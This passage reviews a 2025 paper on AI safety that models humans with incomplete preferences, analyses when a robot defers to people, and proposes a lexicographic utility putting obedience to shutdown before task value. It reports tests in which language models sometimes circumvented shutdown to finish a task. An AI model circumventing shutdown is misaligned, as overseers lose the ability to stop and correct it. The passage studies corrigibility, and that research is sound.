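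A person may also be unable to compare two options, for example when one hotel is cheaper and the other more comfortable. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models such a person as having several utility functions. If the researchers training a robot force her to choose anyway, she may choose differently each time and appear to make errors. A robot that is certain of its estimate will then never defer to her. If she is rational and can instead report that she can't compare the options, no other action does better on all her utility functions than deferring to her. This is weaker than the original theorem, because another action may be just as permissible. Benavoli and colleagues say a robot in that position takes no action.

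Benavoli and colleagues also answer criticisms that closely match Neth's. They respond to the suggestion that robots should use sets of probabilities by arguing that a robot can use ordinary Bayesian learning to learn that a human's preferences are incomplete, so the robot itself doesn't need to be averse to ambiguity. They also argue that approximate updating is much better than ignoring uncertainty, and that humans have no incentive to lie to a robot that serves their interests. These replies answer only part of the case, because they agree with Neth that deference to a fallible human is not guaranteed in their own model, and they accept that how a robot should update over time remains an open problem.

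For shutdown itself, they propose a stricter rule. They cite tests by Schlatter and co-authors in which language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes circumvented a shutdown to finish a task. A fixed bonus for obeying may not prevent this, because if obeying is worth 10 and each task is worth 1, eleven tasks outweigh it. They therefore use a lexicographic utility, under which the robot compares options by obedience first and considers the task only to break ties.

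This rule can be too strict when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive, since driving always risks a fatal accident. They think a shutdown instruction is clear enough to avoid most of this difficulty, if people build systems that can stop safely. But a robust agent would rank its actions first by their worst-case chance of obeying. If its actions differed in that chance by even one in a billion, it would ignore the value of the task.
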